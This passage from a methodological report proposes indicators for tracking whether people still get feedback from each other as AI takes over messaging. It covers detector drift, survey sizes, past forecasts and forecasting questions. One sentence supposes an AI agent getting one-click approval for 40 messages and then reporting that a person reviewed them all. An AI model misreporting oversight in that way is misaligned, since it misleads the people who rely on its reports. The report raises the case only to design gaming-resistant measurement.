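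People who delegate a message can still exercise judgment, for example by deciding to turn down an invitation and letting an agent choose the words. To find out whether people can still correct each other, a survey could ask two questions about a recent message: "Did you decide its main point?" and "Did you read the reply yourself?" Both answers must be yes for feedback to work, since criticism has no effect if only the recipient's agent reads it.

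### How a detector can create a false alarm

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of people who turn to AI first. They want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (known as 80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of people they need in each wave of the survey is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

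where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.12. This gives 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800. A survey of 1,000 people would have the same chance of detecting a change only if the share rose to about 14%.

Researchers need a larger sample when they use a text detector, because it misclassifies some texts. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.99, a real rise from 10% to 12% raises the share of flagged texts from 8.9% to about 10.5%. Researchers would need about 5,500 texts per wave to detect that increase.

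Suppose AI use stays at 10%, but the detector's specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The flagged share rises from 8.9% to 10.7%. If researchers apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity, their estimate of AI use rises from 10.0% to 12.3%, although only the detector's accuracy has changed.

A larger sample makes this worse. The change in specificity would produce a statistically significant rise about three times in four with 3,800 texts per wave, and almost every time with 20,000. Large samples reduce random error, but they make researchers more confident in a result that comes from a faulty instrument.

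Changes of this size occur. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Ordinary trained detectors increasingly mistook the newer abstracts for AI text. Two methods that adapt to new writing did better, but one still recognised only 85.9% of the human abstracts from 2020, compared with 91.1% of those from 2010. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that several detectors also gave higher AI scores to human academic writing from after ChatGPT's release. That evidence is less certain, because some of the later writers may have used AI without saying so.

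A change in the mix of texts could also raise the number of flags by itself. Detectors catch more AI writing in longer texts, and in Visokay and colleagues' data, the share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% in 2019 to 54% in 2026. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for length, which a simple count of flags would not do.

Researchers can check for falling specificity by testing the detector in every wave on new texts that people wrote under supervision. About 760 such texts per wave would give an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 0.99 to 0.97. When the detector's maker releases a new version, researchers should run the old and new versions on the same texts for at least one wave to separate the effect of the update from any change in the writing.

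### A panel of indicators

No single measure meets all five requirements, but a panel of several could be more reliable if their errors have different causes. The panel proposed below includes thresholds for closer investigation, which are not known tipping points.

| Indicator | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turning first to a person for advice or comfort | Survey of 4,000 adults | Falls 4 points below the baseline |
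| Personal messages that an agent sent unread | Same survey, using each person's last ten messages | Reaches 5% |
| No route to a person | Test contacts with 300 companies and public offices | Rises 10 points |
| Peer reviewers who let AI judge a paper | Anonymous survey, checked against a detector | Rises 5 points |
| Matters that agents settle with nobody reading the exchange | Audited company counts, leaving out scheduling | Doubles in a year |
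| Planted mistakes that another person points out | Pairs of colleagues who comment on each other's drafts | Falls 10 points |

The last indicator directly measures whether people still correct each other. Volunteers would agree to exchange drafts, some of which contained a mistake that the researchers had added. The researchers would record whether a colleague or AI pointed out each mistake, because AI might catch more of them than a colleague would, and drafts could then improve even if people corrected each other less.

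More indicators also mean more false alarms. If each of the six has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any wave, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Requiring two indicators to cross their thresholds in the same wave reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 3%. The 3% figure would be higher if the indicators shared a source of error, as the two from the same survey might.

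Organisations would also have reasons to improve their figures without changing much else. A company could let customers reach a person only after a two-hour wait, so testers would need a time limit. An agent could ask its owner to approve 40 messages with one click, then report that a person had reviewed them all. To make this harder, the researchers could publish their definitions in advance but keep the list of test companies and the wording of the test problems secret.

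Such a panel has a European precedent. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes from a consortium of fact-checking and research organisations and a Spanish university. The consortium applies the same indicators to several large platforms and repeats the measurement. The indicators include how widely misinformation spreads, whether its regular sources earn money from it, and how much influence they have compared with credible sources.

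The project also shows the danger of relying on companies' data. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that Science Feedback requested data under EU law in January 2026 and had received no response by publication. It had to use public signals to infer who was earning money, and could do so only for YouTube and Facebook. A panel on human feedback should therefore be able to continue without company records. Of the six indicators proposed here, only the count of exchanges between agents depends on them.

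A national statistics office could run the surveys, since it already has the samples and the public's trust. A university consortium could handle the test contacts and the exchange of drafts, and a regulator could audit the companies' counts. AI companies and firms that sell detectors should not choose the thresholds, because a high or low result could affect their business.

### How past forecasts turned out

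The best-known forecast about AI content is that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. It spread through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. The report said experts estimated that "as much as" 90% of online content "may" be synthetic by 2026. Its only source for the estimate was a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a consultant on technology and politics.

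Schick gave different versions of the forecast in interviews at the time. In February 2021 she told Schaefer (2021), in *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that AI had wholly or partly generated all the content people engage with. Schaefer mentioned that an expert in the book had suggested three to five years, which may be where the 2026 date came from. That April, in Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, Schick cited what she called a "punchy stat", that some experts thought up to 90% of audiovisual content would be synthetic by the end of the decade.

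Europol's version covered all online content, not just audio and video, and had an earlier deadline than the one Schick gave in April 2021. Harrison, in *Experts*, then used a headline that changed "may" to "will" and dropped "as much as". The original expert might have been Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia. Schick praised the company just before she gave the 90% figure. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalls predicting about five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025.

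The headline version of Europol's forecast was wrong for text. AI had written or edited about 24% of web pages by August 2026, and the highest recent estimate, for new English articles, is about 50%. Europol's own wording is almost impossible to score, because any figure up to 90% fits "as much as". Europol also counted media that AI had only "manipulated", which could include every photo that a phone sharpens automatically. The forecast about audiovisual content runs to the end of the decade.

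Cloudflare's forecast, by contrast, was too late. In March 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots would overtake people online in 2027. Osmonbekov puts the predicted date at the end of that year, about 21 months away. Prince announced the crossover less than three months after making the prediction. In a post quoted in FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), he wrote that the forecast had first been the end of 2027, then early 2027.

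Whether the forecast was too cautious depends on the measure. The predicted date of late 2027 was about a year and a half too late for web page requests, more than half of which now come from bots. It was about four years too late according to Thales, another company that tracks bots, which dates the crossover to 2023. For all web requests, the crossover has not yet happened, since bots made only about a third of them. The summary in the OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) describes a forecast about AI bots, whereas the June figure included every kind of bot.

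Analysts' forecasts for customer service are even harder to score. In 2022 the research firm Gartner predicted that AI would automate 10% of contact-centre interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%. That forecast was probably too low, if anything. Klarna and Salesforce report far higher shares, but they are not typical companies, and no count covers the whole industry. In 2025 Gartner predicted that AI would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person by 2029. Unless someone defines "common" beforehand, a company could reach 80% by applying the word mainly to problems that AI can solve.

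### Two questions for forecasters

A forecast that names a source, a date and a threshold avoids most of these problems. Forecasters can then give a probability and receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.49, and one who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.01.

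The first question, based on an existing Pew Research Center survey, is whether at least 15% of US adults will say in 2027 that they use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice. The figure for February 2026 was 10%.

- The answer is yes if a Pew survey of US adults conducted in 2027, and published by June 30, 2028, gives a figure of 15% or more.
- If Pew publishes several such surveys, the one with the latest interviews counts.
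- If Pew reports the figure only as a share of chatbot users, forecasters multiply it by the share of adults who use chatbots in the same survey.
- If Pew runs no such survey or substantially changes the question, the forecast is void.

A five-point rise would be much larger than sampling error in a survey of about 5,000 people. But it would show only that more people use AI this way, not that they ask each other less.

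The second question is "Between 2027 and 2028, will the share of large US companies that offer customers no working route to a person rise by at least 10 percentage points?" It tracks the loss of human contact more directly, but someone would have to collect the data.

- An independent group draws a random sample of 300 companies from a published list of those with more than a million US customers, and tests the same companies in April of both years.
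- Three testers contact each company on different weekdays about a billing error, using any phone number or chat service that it offers to customers.
- A company has no working route if none of the three testers reaches an employee within 30 minutes.
- If a tester cannot tell whether a voice is human, the group asks the company, and counts the voice as AI if the company does not answer within two weeks.
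- Companies that close or merge drop out of both years' figures.
- If the group tests fewer than 250 companies in both years, the forecast is void.
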